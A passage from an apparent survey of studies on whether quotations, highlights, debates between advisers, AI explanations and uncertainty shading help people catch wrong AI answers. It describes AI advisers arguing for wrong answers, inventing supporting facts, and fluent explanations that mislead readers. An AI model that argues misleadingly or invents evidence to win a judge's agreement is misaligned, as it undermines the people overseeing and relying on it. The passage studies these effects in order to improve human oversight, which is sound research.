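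The paper's title refers to the usual score for such systems, F1, which measures how closely the output overlaps with the answers and sentences that annotators marked as correct. The version that combines answers and sentences ranked the three systems in exactly the reverse order of how well people could judge them. A system that answers wrongly but shows exactly where its wrong answer came from scores zero for both the answer and the sentences, although those are the sentences a user needs to spot the mistake. Schuff and colleagues proposed measuring how often the answer appears in the chosen sentences instead:

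LocA = *I* / (*A* + *O*)

Here *A* is the number of answers, *I* the number found inside the chosen sentences and *O* the number found elsewhere in the text. The original system scored 60.5%, the one with the penalty 67.9% and the one that discards the rest of the text 70.6%. People accepted fewer wrong answers from the systems with higher scores, but with only three systems, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

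### Stories too long for the time allowed

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds with a full text to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Most of the texts were science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which take roughly 20 minutes to read.

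The researchers hired 14 professional writers to argue for one answer or the other. For each assigned answer, a writer wrote a short argument and chose one to three snippets from the story, each up to 250 characters long. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader picked the answer they had argued for, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong. Some readers saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the story, the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took the reader to the highlighted passage in the story.

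The published accuracy figures are grouped by how the researchers chose the wrong answer. In an earlier study, some people answered the same questions in a hurry and others answered them after reading the whole story. A wrong answer qualified if it often misled the hurried readers, if those who read the whole story rated it the most tempting, or both.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
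|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by four to ten points, but adding the arguments reduced that gain. Workers also finished faster with snippets, taking a median of 54 seconds, compared with 69 with the story alone. In a later survey, those who said they had read the snippets had been more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Careful workers may have been more likely to read the snippets, so the survey is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

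Each additional snippet for an answer also made the same workers 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, or 4.2 points when they saw arguments as well. The writers could pick up to three snippets for either answer, so an answer with more snippets did not necessarily have a better case.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave selected freelance judges five minutes per decision and let them abstain. Judges with the story and snippets were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. With the arguments added, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, and a second round of counter-arguments changed little. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the arguments may have had no effect.

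The researchers then changed the payment so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Among judges with snippets, wrong answers fell from 17.1% to 13.7%, but right answers also fell, from 74.8% to 63.3%. The judges lost more than three right answers for each wrong answer they avoided. This suggests that a "can't decide" button is worthwhile mainly when a wrong answer does much more damage than no answer.

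### True quotations for wrong answers

A story from the follow-up shows how an accurate quotation can support a wrong answer. An alien ship has captured a group of people, and the question is about the ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters.

The writers for both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer for the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, but the story never mentions bounty hunters. The quotation supports everything the two answers have in common, but it is not evidence for either answer on the one point where they differ. A reader who finds the quotation in the story may still take that as confirmation.

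In a different kind of example, from the single-round study, the question is what shows that Si, a retired space pilot, is humble. The right answer is that Si has no idea people at a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch, and its writer quoted a line saying that Si "would have preferred something a bit more tangible". That line is also in the story, but wanting a more useful reward isn't the same as being humble. The reader has to judge whether the quotation supports the answer, and checking that it appears in the story won't help.

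### Stories the reader never sees

In the other long-story experiments, judges couldn't open the story and saw only what others showed them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of stories and questions. An adviser who had read the story argued for one of two answers and could quote short extracts, which the program marked in yellow to show they were word for word. In one arrangement, a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In the other, two advisers argued for opposite answers. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

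Most of the human advisers were on New York University's debate team. In 91% of the debates, judges started with almost no idea of the answer, giving each option a 45% to 55% chance of being right. They chose the right answer in 74% of sessions with one human adviser and 84% with two debating (p = 0.04). Debates between copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had no such advantage over sessions with a single copy.

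*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human advisers with GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model. The system wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. A program compared every quotation with the story, and judges were to trust only those it marked as verified. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

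| Help for a judge who can't read the story | Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| Two opposing advisers | 84% | 78% | 88% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people with two advisers came close to the 89% that readers with full access had scored on hard questions in an earlier study. Khan and colleagues selected their questions more strictly and expect readers with full access to score above 89% on them. The gains with advisers were far larger than those from snippets in the timed experiment, but they don't measure the effect of quotations alone, because the advisers also supplied arguments.

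The check on quotations matters most when the reader can't see the source. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, an adviser with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to notice. But the check only shows that the quoted words are in the text, so the judge still can't see the sentences around them.

Michael and colleagues read the human sessions that ended in a wrong decision. With one adviser, 52% of the errors occurred because the judge failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. Single advisers defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With two advisers, the one with the right answer had a motive to supply the missing evidence, but in 46% of the errors that adviser failed to use an important part of it. Khan and colleagues likewise found that a common reason for mistakes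 in debates was that the adviser with the right answer chose poor quotations.

### Does evidence help because it is new?

Most of these results fit the idea. Justifications added little when the whole question was on the screen, snippets helped people who had no time to read, and quotations accompanied much larger gains when people had no access to the text. In the timed experiment, every snippet was also in the story on the screen, so "new" has to mean new to this reader in the time available. Arguments about the snippets, which mostly reinterpreted what readers already had, didn't help.

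The closest thing to a direct test is a pilot for that experiment, in which Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds. If snippets help by replacing reading, people who see only the story should gain most from extra time. They did, but all the differences were very small, and people were generally slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. Reading such a story takes much longer than 120 seconds, so the pilot doesn't show what happens once people can read all of it.

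The book review results don't fit so well. When the AI was wrong about a book, highlights for its answer made people about 5% more accurate than confidence alone, although they already had the highlighted words. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so workers learned to rely on it less. Experts in the quiz-bowl experiment also gained most from highlights, which included words in a question they were already reading. Readers may learn from such highlights how the system reached its answer, even if they learn nothing new about the subject. But the beer highlights gave readers the same kind of information and made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

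The amount of new text also predicts little. With one human adviser, judges in the study by Michael and colleagues saw more quoted text per round than with two (402 characters against 362), and had more rounds (4.0 against 2.7). By the end they had seen 5.8% of the story instead of 3.5%, and were less accurate. The researchers also measured how much judges learned from the evidence. If *p*₀ is the probability that a judge gave the right answer at the start and *p*ₜ the probability at the end, the information gained is:

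log₂(*p*ₜ / *p*₀)

A judge gains one bit when their confidence in the right answer rises from 50% to 100%, and loses one when it falls from 50% to 25%. On average, judges gained 0.09 bits per round with two human advisers and 0.01 with one. The single adviser's quotations were just as new and accurate, but many moved judges towards the wrong answer.

New evidence seems to help when it bears on the difference between the right answer and the wrong one. The line about the ship's masters was new to anyone who hadn't reached it in the story, but it still gave readers no way to tell the two answers apart. This would also explain why a sentence about Saint Anthony of Padua could make him seem more convincing as the patron saint of adoptive parents. The idea is an interpretation based on comparing separate experiments. None of them kept the question and the evidence the same while varying whether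 people could see the full text, and the tasks, the people and the AI's accuracy also differed between them.

Evidence may also stop being new to people as they get better at finding it themselves. Jain and colleagues report that showing fact-checkers search results and quotations helped them at first but not once they had gained practice. Those fact-checkers could search the web, so with practice they may have been finding the same pages without the assistant.

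An AI system that selects quotations to support its own answer is like the single adviser in the long-story experiments, though it needn't intend to mislead and is usually right more than half the time. A second search for the best evidence against the answer would bring readers closer to having two advisers. However, in the studies that Jain and colleagues review, showing explanations for opposing answers side by side reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

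## Highlighting the words that support an answer

Even a quotation that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one helps only if the reader notices the relevant words. Highlights can point to those words, but different kinds of highlight mark different things, and the reader has to make a different comparison for each. The table below uses the example of the Harwick lighthouse, where the system gave 1911, the year the lighthouse was completed, as the year it opened to visitors.

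| What the system marks | In the lighthouse example | What the reader has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The answer in the passage | "1911" | The question with the words around the year |
| The supporting sentence | "Builders completed the lighthouse in 1911" | The question with that sentence |
| Matched phrases | "the lighthouse", in the same colour in question and passage | The two phrases with each other, then the rest of the question with the rest of the sentence |
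| Doubtful text | "1911" in the system's answer, in red | The marked words with a source, which the reader may have to find |

Highlights on the answer, the sentence or the matched phrases all give readers reasons to believe the answer, and only highlights on doubtful text give them reasons to reject it.

### Linking the question to the passage

Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, worked out a strict format for matched phrases. One of their questions is "how many seats in university of michigan stadium", and the passage ends with "Its official capacity is 107,601." To explain the answer, an annotator goes through these steps:

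1. Choose the one sentence that gives the answer, here the one about capacity.
2. Mark the answer in it, "107,601".
3. Link each phrase in the question to the phrase in the sentence that refers to the same thing. Here "university of michigan stadium" goes with "Its".
4. Replace the linked phrases with a letter. This leaves "how many seats in X" and "X's official capacity is ANSWER".

A reader who accepts the link then only has to decide whether the second pattern answers the first. An explanation consists of the sentence, the answer and a list of pairs, each joining a phrase in the question to a phrase in the sentence. Only 12 of 100 sampled links joined identical wording, whereas the highlights in the quiz-bowl experiment marked only words that the question and the document shared. Among questions with a correct short answer in the passage, 77% had an explanation of this kind, and most of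 the others needed more than one sentence.

The format separates two kinds of mistake. In the lighthouse example, the link is correct because both phrases refer to the Harwick lighthouse, but "Builders completed X in ANSWER" doesn't answer "when did X open to visitors". Lamm and colleagues call this a predicate error. If the system had taken its year from a sentence about another town's lighthouse, the link would be wrong, which is a reference error.

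To test whether the links help people, the researchers took 50 wrong answers from a strong question-answering system of the time. They added 50 right answers to questions the system had not been confident enough to answer, so that the right answers wouldn't be too easy to recognise. They divided 354 raters into three groups, and each rater judged an average of about 41 answers. All the raters saw the question, the passage and the highlighted answer. The first group (121 people) saw only these, the second (117) also saw the supporting sentence highlighted, and the third (116) also saw both the supporting sentence and the linked phrases.

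The researchers told the raters that an automated system had produced the highlights, that it had used the highlighted information to find its answers, and that it was wrong about half the time. In fact, the researchers had made the links by hand to imitate a model that reasons in this way.

| What raters saw highlighted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
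| Answer only | 90.4% | about 44.6% | 67.5% |
| Answer and sentence | 92.4% | 47.1% | 69.7% |
| Answer, sentence and linked phrases | 90.6% | 49.7% | 70.2% |

(The 44.6% follows from the other two figures in its row, since half the answers were right.)

Linked phrases raised error detection by about five points. Lamm and colleagues checked this with a statistical model that accounts for differences in rater care and question difficulty. In that model, the links raised the odds of rejecting a wrong answer by about 28%, with a 0.015 probability of no real gain. The evidence for the highlighted sentence alone was weaker, with a probability of 0.08. The links helped with both kinds of mistake.

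In the same statistical model, raters were significantly less likely to accept right answers when they saw linked phrases, although the raw percentages barely differ. They called 73.1% of answers right when only the answer was marked and 70.5% when they saw the links, so part of the gain may come from raters becoming slightly more suspicious of every answer. Even with the best display, they accepted half the wrong answers, although they knew that about half of all the answers were wrong.

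Because people made the links, the experiment measures what good links could do. Lamm and colleagues also trained a model to produce links. When they gave it the right answer, about 68% of its links matched the annotators', and it found about 61% of the annotators' links. Users of a real system in 2020 would have seen many faulty links. A faulty link under a wrong answer might expose the mistake or add to the confusion, and the experiment can't show which.

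### Highlights in a model's own reasoning

By 2025, language models could place the highlights themselves. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a model to mark which facts in a question its reasoning uses. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. The prompt begins with eight worked examples, followed by an instruction. The model repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning and puts the same numbered tags around phrases that refer to those facts. A small program turns the tags into colours, so that each fact has the same colour in the question and in the reasoning.

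In 15 examples, the researchers tagged by hand the facts needed to answer each question, then had GPT-4o extend the examples to each new set of questions. The tags also improved the models' own accuracy, perhaps because the models overlooked fewer conditions. The gain across five models from 2024 was about 2.6 points on both arithmetic and question answering.

For the test with people, Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 tagged responses from the five models. Half answered arithmetic word problems and half answered questions about a short text, and in each half 30 responses were right and 30 wrong. They then removed the tags to make a plain version of each response. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only highlighted responses or only plain ones. Each student judged ten, with two minutes per question and no scratch paper or outside help.

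| | Time per question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Highlighted reasoning | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |

Highlights cut the time spent on each question by 15 seconds, or about a quarter, but they also made wrong answers easier to believe. Students with highlights missed 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students with plain text.

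The evidence is stronger for the drop on wrong answers than for the rise on right answers. Scores varied widely between students, with published spreads of 20 to 30 points. If these spreads are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about the same size, the drop is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. The rise is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

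One scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that the student had judged the answer incorrect. Students with plain text were slower and so probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right, which matches the pattern in the table. How much of the 17-point gap this explains depends on how many judgments timed out.

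Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and estimate how people would do on an ordinary mix of answers. If a model is right with probability *M*, and people judge right answers correctly with probability *R* and wrong ones with probability *W*, their overall accuracy is:

*P* = *M* × *R* + (1 − *M*) × *W*

With the figures above, highlights raise overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time, for example when 900 of its 1,000 answers are right.

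| Out of 1,000 answers | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 45 |
| All mistakes | 218 | 185 |

(The last row differs slightly from the sum of the rounded rows above it.)

The highlighted version leads to fewer mistakes in total, but to 17 more cases of people accepting a wrong answer, which these aids are supposed to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average gain of 3.3 points across their test sets, partly because the models answer better with tags. On one set of spatial questions, where no model got more than about 72% right, they estimate a loss for all five models. The calculation also assumes that people check as carefully when one answer in ten is wrong as they did when half were.

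### Real facts and a wrong conclusion

One wrong answer that students accepted was to a question about how much more money a man called Arash needs to raise for a music festival. The festival costs ¥420, a youth club will cover one fifth of that, and Arash has ¥90.

The model correctly calculates that the club will pay ¥84. It then notes that Arash has ¥6 more than the club's share, which is irrelevant. It subtracts his ¥90 from ¥420 and answers ¥330. The right answer is ¥246, because the model should also have subtracted the club's ¥84.

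A reader who follows the colours finds one fifth, ¥420 and ¥90 in both the reasoning and the question. All three facts are correct, and the model has used each one. Its mistake is leaving out a subtraction, and highlights can't mark a missing step. To catch the mistake, the reader has to do the calculation instead of matching colours, and the highlights don't make that easier.

In another case, the text describes an American football game in which Garrett Hartley kicked field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter and ended the game with a third from 37 yards. Asked how many he kicked in that quarter, the model answered two and didn't highlight the 37-yard kick. The highlights draw the reader's attention to the two kicks the model counted and away from the one it missed, much as a passage that misled a question-answering system could mislead its users for the same reason.

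Students also accepted an answer that counted all six regions an uprising reached when the question asked how many it started in, and another that gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In both cases, the highlighted facts could be accurate even though the answer was wrong.

These cases support a general argument against highlighting the evidence for an answer. Highlighting makes the rest of the text seem safe to skip, and what an answer wrongly leaves out is by definition in the rest of the text. Students may also have been faster with highlights because they checked whether the colours matched, which takes less time than checking whether the answer follows. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't record where they looked, but it fits both the speed and the missed errors.

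The results of Lamm and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since their highlights helped people reject wrong answers. The most likely reason is that the errors were in different places. When a system takes an answer from one sentence, the mistake is usually in how that sentence relates to the question, and linked phrases lead the reader to compare the two. When an answer takes several reasoning steps, the mistake can be in a step between the highlighted facts. The studies also differed in other ways. Lamm and colleagues made the links by hand, and even their comparison group saw the answer highlighted. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Ramírez and colleagues (2019) found that good highlights sped up people's decisions in classification tasks, while poor ones made those decisions less accurate.

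Linking phrases in the question to matching phrases in the evidence could in principle expose some omissions. For the question about the patron saint of adoptive parents, such a display could have shown the reader that nothing in the evidence matched "adoptive parents". Neither study tested a display that marks what is missing from the evidence.

### Marking the doubtful words instead

A designer can also reverse the signal and mark the words that are most likely to be wrong. Many language models make this cheap, because they assign a probability to each piece of text as they write it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, shaded each word of a medical answer in a deeper red the less probable it had been. If the log-probabilities of the pieces of a word average ℓ, the word's uncertainty is:

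*u* = 1 − exp(ℓ)

A word in two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets an uncertainty of 0.4. This measures how likely the model was to write something else there, not how likely the statement is to be false. A word in a true sentence will be marked red if the model gave similar probabilities to "opened" and "welcomed", and a wrong year will go unmarked if the model gave it a high probability.

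The experiment had 192 participants, 48 in each of four groups, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which was right on four and wrong on four. They could also follow links and search the web. People who saw red shading agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information (73.0% against 67.4%).

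| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Doubtful words in red | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Acceptance rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, and accuracy didn't improve. The overall rise in agreement was statistically significant, with no sign that the shading affected right and wrong answers differently. So a warning signal had much the same effect as a reassuring one. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. A wrong answer with little red in it may have looked as if it had been checked. Participants disagreed about the shading, though some found it a useful guide to what needed checking.

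An earlier experiment found the opposite effect. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer law-school reasoning questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then again after advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the advice with its uncertain words highlighted, some with a standing warning to verify it, and some in a form that gave guidance without stating the answer. These changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but also on good advice. Highlighting had the least effect of the three, and it worsened people's impressions of the advice. The results may differ from the medical study's because participants answered alone first. Someone who already has an answer can take a highlighted word as a reason to keep it, while someone without one can only use it to judge the AI's answer.

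Marking seems to work better when the doubtful item is a single fact that people can easily look up. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used an AI search tool to compare products. They rarely asked a follow-up question when the tool gave a small figure for cargo space without any marking, but were more likely to ask one when a colour showed low confidence in the figure. On routine tasks, where the tool was mostly right, accuracy stayed high with or without the colours, so the marking didn't put people off good answers. The average rating of the search experience fell from 4.2 without highlighting to 3.9 when only low-confidence figures had a colour, and to 3.7 when high-confidence figures had one too.

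Longer texts contain more doubtful statements than anyone will check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a display that ranks these statements, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen regular users of language models reviewed one text with each display. They could check only five statements per text before passing the text on to an imagined teammate.

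With the simple labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that turned out to be sound. With the ranked list, they used 0.13 and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly with the ranking and 62.5% with the labels, but the group was so small that this difference could be chance. Nobody reviewed a text without marking, so the study doesn't show whether marking made people more or less willing to accept sound statements. It also measured how many of the checked statements were real errors, but not how many errors the list left out.

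Some participants worried about this. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time looking through the unmarked text for problems the system might have missed, which used up some of the effort the list had saved. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes the same risk for a method that estimates the uncertainty of each statement from a model's internal states. Readers who see part of an answer marked may reasonably assume that someone has checked the rest. The risk is greatest for confident errors, because methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers give their lowest uncertainty scores to a false claim the model repeats every time.

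How many errors a display misses depends on its detector. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, looked for false statements in texts where people had already labelled them. Its marks overlapped at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 labelled passages (74.9%). *SHAM-Bench* attributes 64% of the misses to mistakes in the human labels. Excluding those, the detector missed roughly one real error in nine. That is a good detection rate, but a reader who trusts unmarked text will accept nearly all of the missed errors. The marks also often had the wrong boundaries. Those that were too short left out 31 words of the labelled text on average, enough to leave the false part of a sentence unmarked.

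*SpanUQ* therefore recommends that a display make clear that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, and avoid any visual style suggesting that someone has verified the unmarked text. There is a little evidence that such warnings help. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, only one of the three changes, the standing advice to verify, made people better at telling when to rely on the AI, and only on the reasoning questions. Unlike highlighting, this advice applied to the whole answer and didn't suggest that any part was safe to trust.

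## Showing evidence with or without the AI's own verdict

Passages and highlights leave the final judgment to the reader, but a language model can also give its own verdict. Suppose someone wants to check the claim that the Harwick lighthouse opened to visitors in 1911. A system could show two sentences from the source, a short model-written paragraph concluding that the claim is true because the lighthouse dates from 1911, or both. The paragraph is quicker to read, but it repeats any mistake the model made when it processed the source.

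The AI's verdict may be wrong, and people detect the error when they reject it. People who see only passages have no verdict to reject, so researchers look at how often they judge the same claims correctly.

### Passages, an explanation or both

The best-known comparison is *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which 80 crowd workers each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection whose writers used Wikipedia to compose statements meant to fool other people. The researchers sampled 200 claims, half true and half false, keeping only those that take at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

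Each worker belonged to one of five groups of 16:

- The first group saw only the claim.
- The passages group also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. The first was open, and workers could click to open the others.
- The explanation group saw a short paragraph in which GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave its verdict and its reasons. The model had received the same ten paragraphs.
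- The opposing-explanations group saw two paragraphs by GPT-3.5 side by side, one written to argue that the claim was true and the other that it was false.
- The last group saw both the passages and the explanation, which now carried citations to the passages.

Workers had no time limit, but the instructions discouraged them from looking claims up online. GPT-3.5's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table splits the claims by whether that verdict was right, even for groups that never saw it.

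| What workers saw | Correct where GPT-3.5 was right | Correct where GPT-3.5 was wrong | Correct overall | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | not given |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.01 |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 56% | about 69% | not given |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% | 2.7 |

(The two overall figures marked "about" are estimates that weight the first two columns by 78% and 22%.)

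On average, explanations and passages helped equally, and explanations saved a minute and a half per claim. But when the explanation was wrong, people followed it about two-thirds of the time and did worse than workers who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

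People weren't good at the difficult claims with passages either. Their 54% accuracy was barely better than guessing. The ten paragraphs total nearly 1,900 words and would take around eight minutes to read, so workers who spent two and a half minutes per claim must have skipped most of the text. For about one claim in five, the paragraphs also lacked at least one sentence needed to settle it. GPT-3.5 was right on 80.4% of claims when it had all the necessary sentences and 67.6% when it didn't, so its explanations were more likely to be wrong when the evidence was incomplete. People also did worse on the claims with missing sentences.

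The group with both aids is the most relevant to current chatbots, which commonly give an answer with links. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination adds nothing to passages alone. People took longest with the combined display, and where the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was 43% despite the citations, compared with 54% for passages alone. People who have read a verdict may look through the passages for whatever agrees with it, although Si and colleagues didn't test this.

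The case against the combination is weaker than the case against the explanation alone. Each worker saw only about four claims with a wrong verdict, and results varied a lot between workers. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the gap between 43% and 54% could easily be chance, while the gap between 35% and 54% is less likely to be. Where the explanation was right, the combination did better than passages (87% against 79%), though this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The combination has the highest estimated overall accuracy of the five, so it may be a reasonable choice when a missed error would do little harm.

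Reading the passages also made people more confident, whether they were right or wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 in the groups that saw any aid. The two groups with passages were more confident than the two with explanations only.

### How people caught a wrong verdict

Workers also wrote down how they made each decision. Among those who saw only an explanation and correctly rejected it, 40.7% had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 was given the true claim, written in deliberately ornate language, that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false but then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One worker pointed out that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

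This clue is available only when the model's reasoning conflicts with its verdict. If the model gets a fact wrong and then reasons correctly from it, the explanation is consistent and gives the reader no such clue. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5 did, which would make this clue rarer.

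People who had both passages and an explanation relied on different clues. Of those who rejected a wrong explanation, 63.5% had used the passages and 15.9% had spotted a contradiction. Designers hope for this behaviour when they add evidence, but this group still failed to catch more than half of the wrong verdicts.

People also overruled correct verdicts. In the explanation group, 46.4% of these mistakes came from personal knowledge or guesses. One worker remembered a tour of Alcatraz and was fairly sure the prison had a music room where inmates could earn playing time, but the claim was false. In the group with both aids, the usual causes were misreading the passages (38.1%) and not finding enough in them (28.6%). One false claim was that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that the evidence didn't support this and listed nine tours. A worker who had found only a couple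 of tours in the passages judged the claim true anyway. As with the patron saint of adoptive parents, the passages could show only that support was missing, and the worker didn't treat the missing support as a reason to reject the claim.

### Arguments for both sides

If a single explanation persuades people whether it is right or wrong, adding a second explanation for the opposite verdict might make them compare the two. Si and colleagues found that it did. Opposing explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. Both changes were significant. Because the single explanation was right far more often than wrong, overall accuracy fell to an estimated 69%, slightly below that of passages alone.

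The workers' comments help explain the loss. In 41.8% of cases they chose the side that seemed stronger, and in 26.9% they adopted a verdict because both explanations supported it. GPT-3.5 sometimes declined to argue for the wrong side or argued for it badly. For example, a careful reader can reject its paragraph against the Neptune claim without knowing anything about the planet. The paragraph took proposals for future missions to mean that more than one spacecraft had already visited, and it treated Neptune's 14 known moons as contradicting "more than 13".

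The method fails when the weaker side rests on an invented fact. One claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The paragraph against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, while the paragraph for it repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Both paragraphs were fluent, and a reader who saw only them could not tell which rank was right, whereas a passage with the actual ranking would have settled it.

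Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a related display on problems that people couldn't check for themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Each of the five displays, including the three below, had 25 participants.

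| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Showing arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than showing the answer alone. Palod and colleagues describe it as the only display that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The results are consistent with this, but each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so an 11-point gap between two of them could be due to chance. The other two displays showed the model's step-by-step reasoning, in full or in summary. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, which gave them the same overall accuracy as people who saw arguments on both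 sides (60.4%).

### What an AI fact-checker can show

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind broke the AI's output into smaller parts, which makes it possible to ask which part causes the overreliance. Their checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they trained on demonstrations by skilled human fact-checkers. It goes through five steps, which they illustrate with a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C:

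1. It splits the sentence into separate claims, here that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim, and keeps searching until it has what it needs. Each search returns about five results with a short extract from each page.
3. It selects quotations from the extracts. One gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and another gives the content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g.
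4. It writes its reasoning about each claim, citing the quotations by number, and gives a verdict on each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

A separate program rejects any output whose quotations don't match the extracts word for word. On average, about 33 of the 50 runs behind each confidence score were usable. If 20 of 33 runs return "accurate" for a sentence and 13 return "inaccurate", the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence.

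The checker agreed with expert labels on 87.7% of the 1,918 Gemini sentences, compared with 75.1% for people without AI help. People could therefore easily make the results worse by overruling the checker, so the researchers sent them only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The checker was right on 60.5% of these, and the majority vote of several unaided people was right on 71.3%.

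Replacing the checker's verdicts with people's votes on these 280 sentences corrected about 30 more verdicts than it made wrong, and raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The routing worked because the checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the checker's on the sentences that were difficult for it. However, the researchers chose the 62% limit using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well the method would work on new ones.

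### Nine ways to display the same output

The researchers next tested whether people judge those doubtful sentences better with the checker's help. One group worked without it and nine groups saw different parts of its output, with an average of about 72 raters per group. All raters could search the web, and those shown quotations also saw the search results. The table compares each display against no help, using the researchers' significance tests.

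| What raters saw | Where the checker was right | Where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quotations | More accurate | No reliable change |
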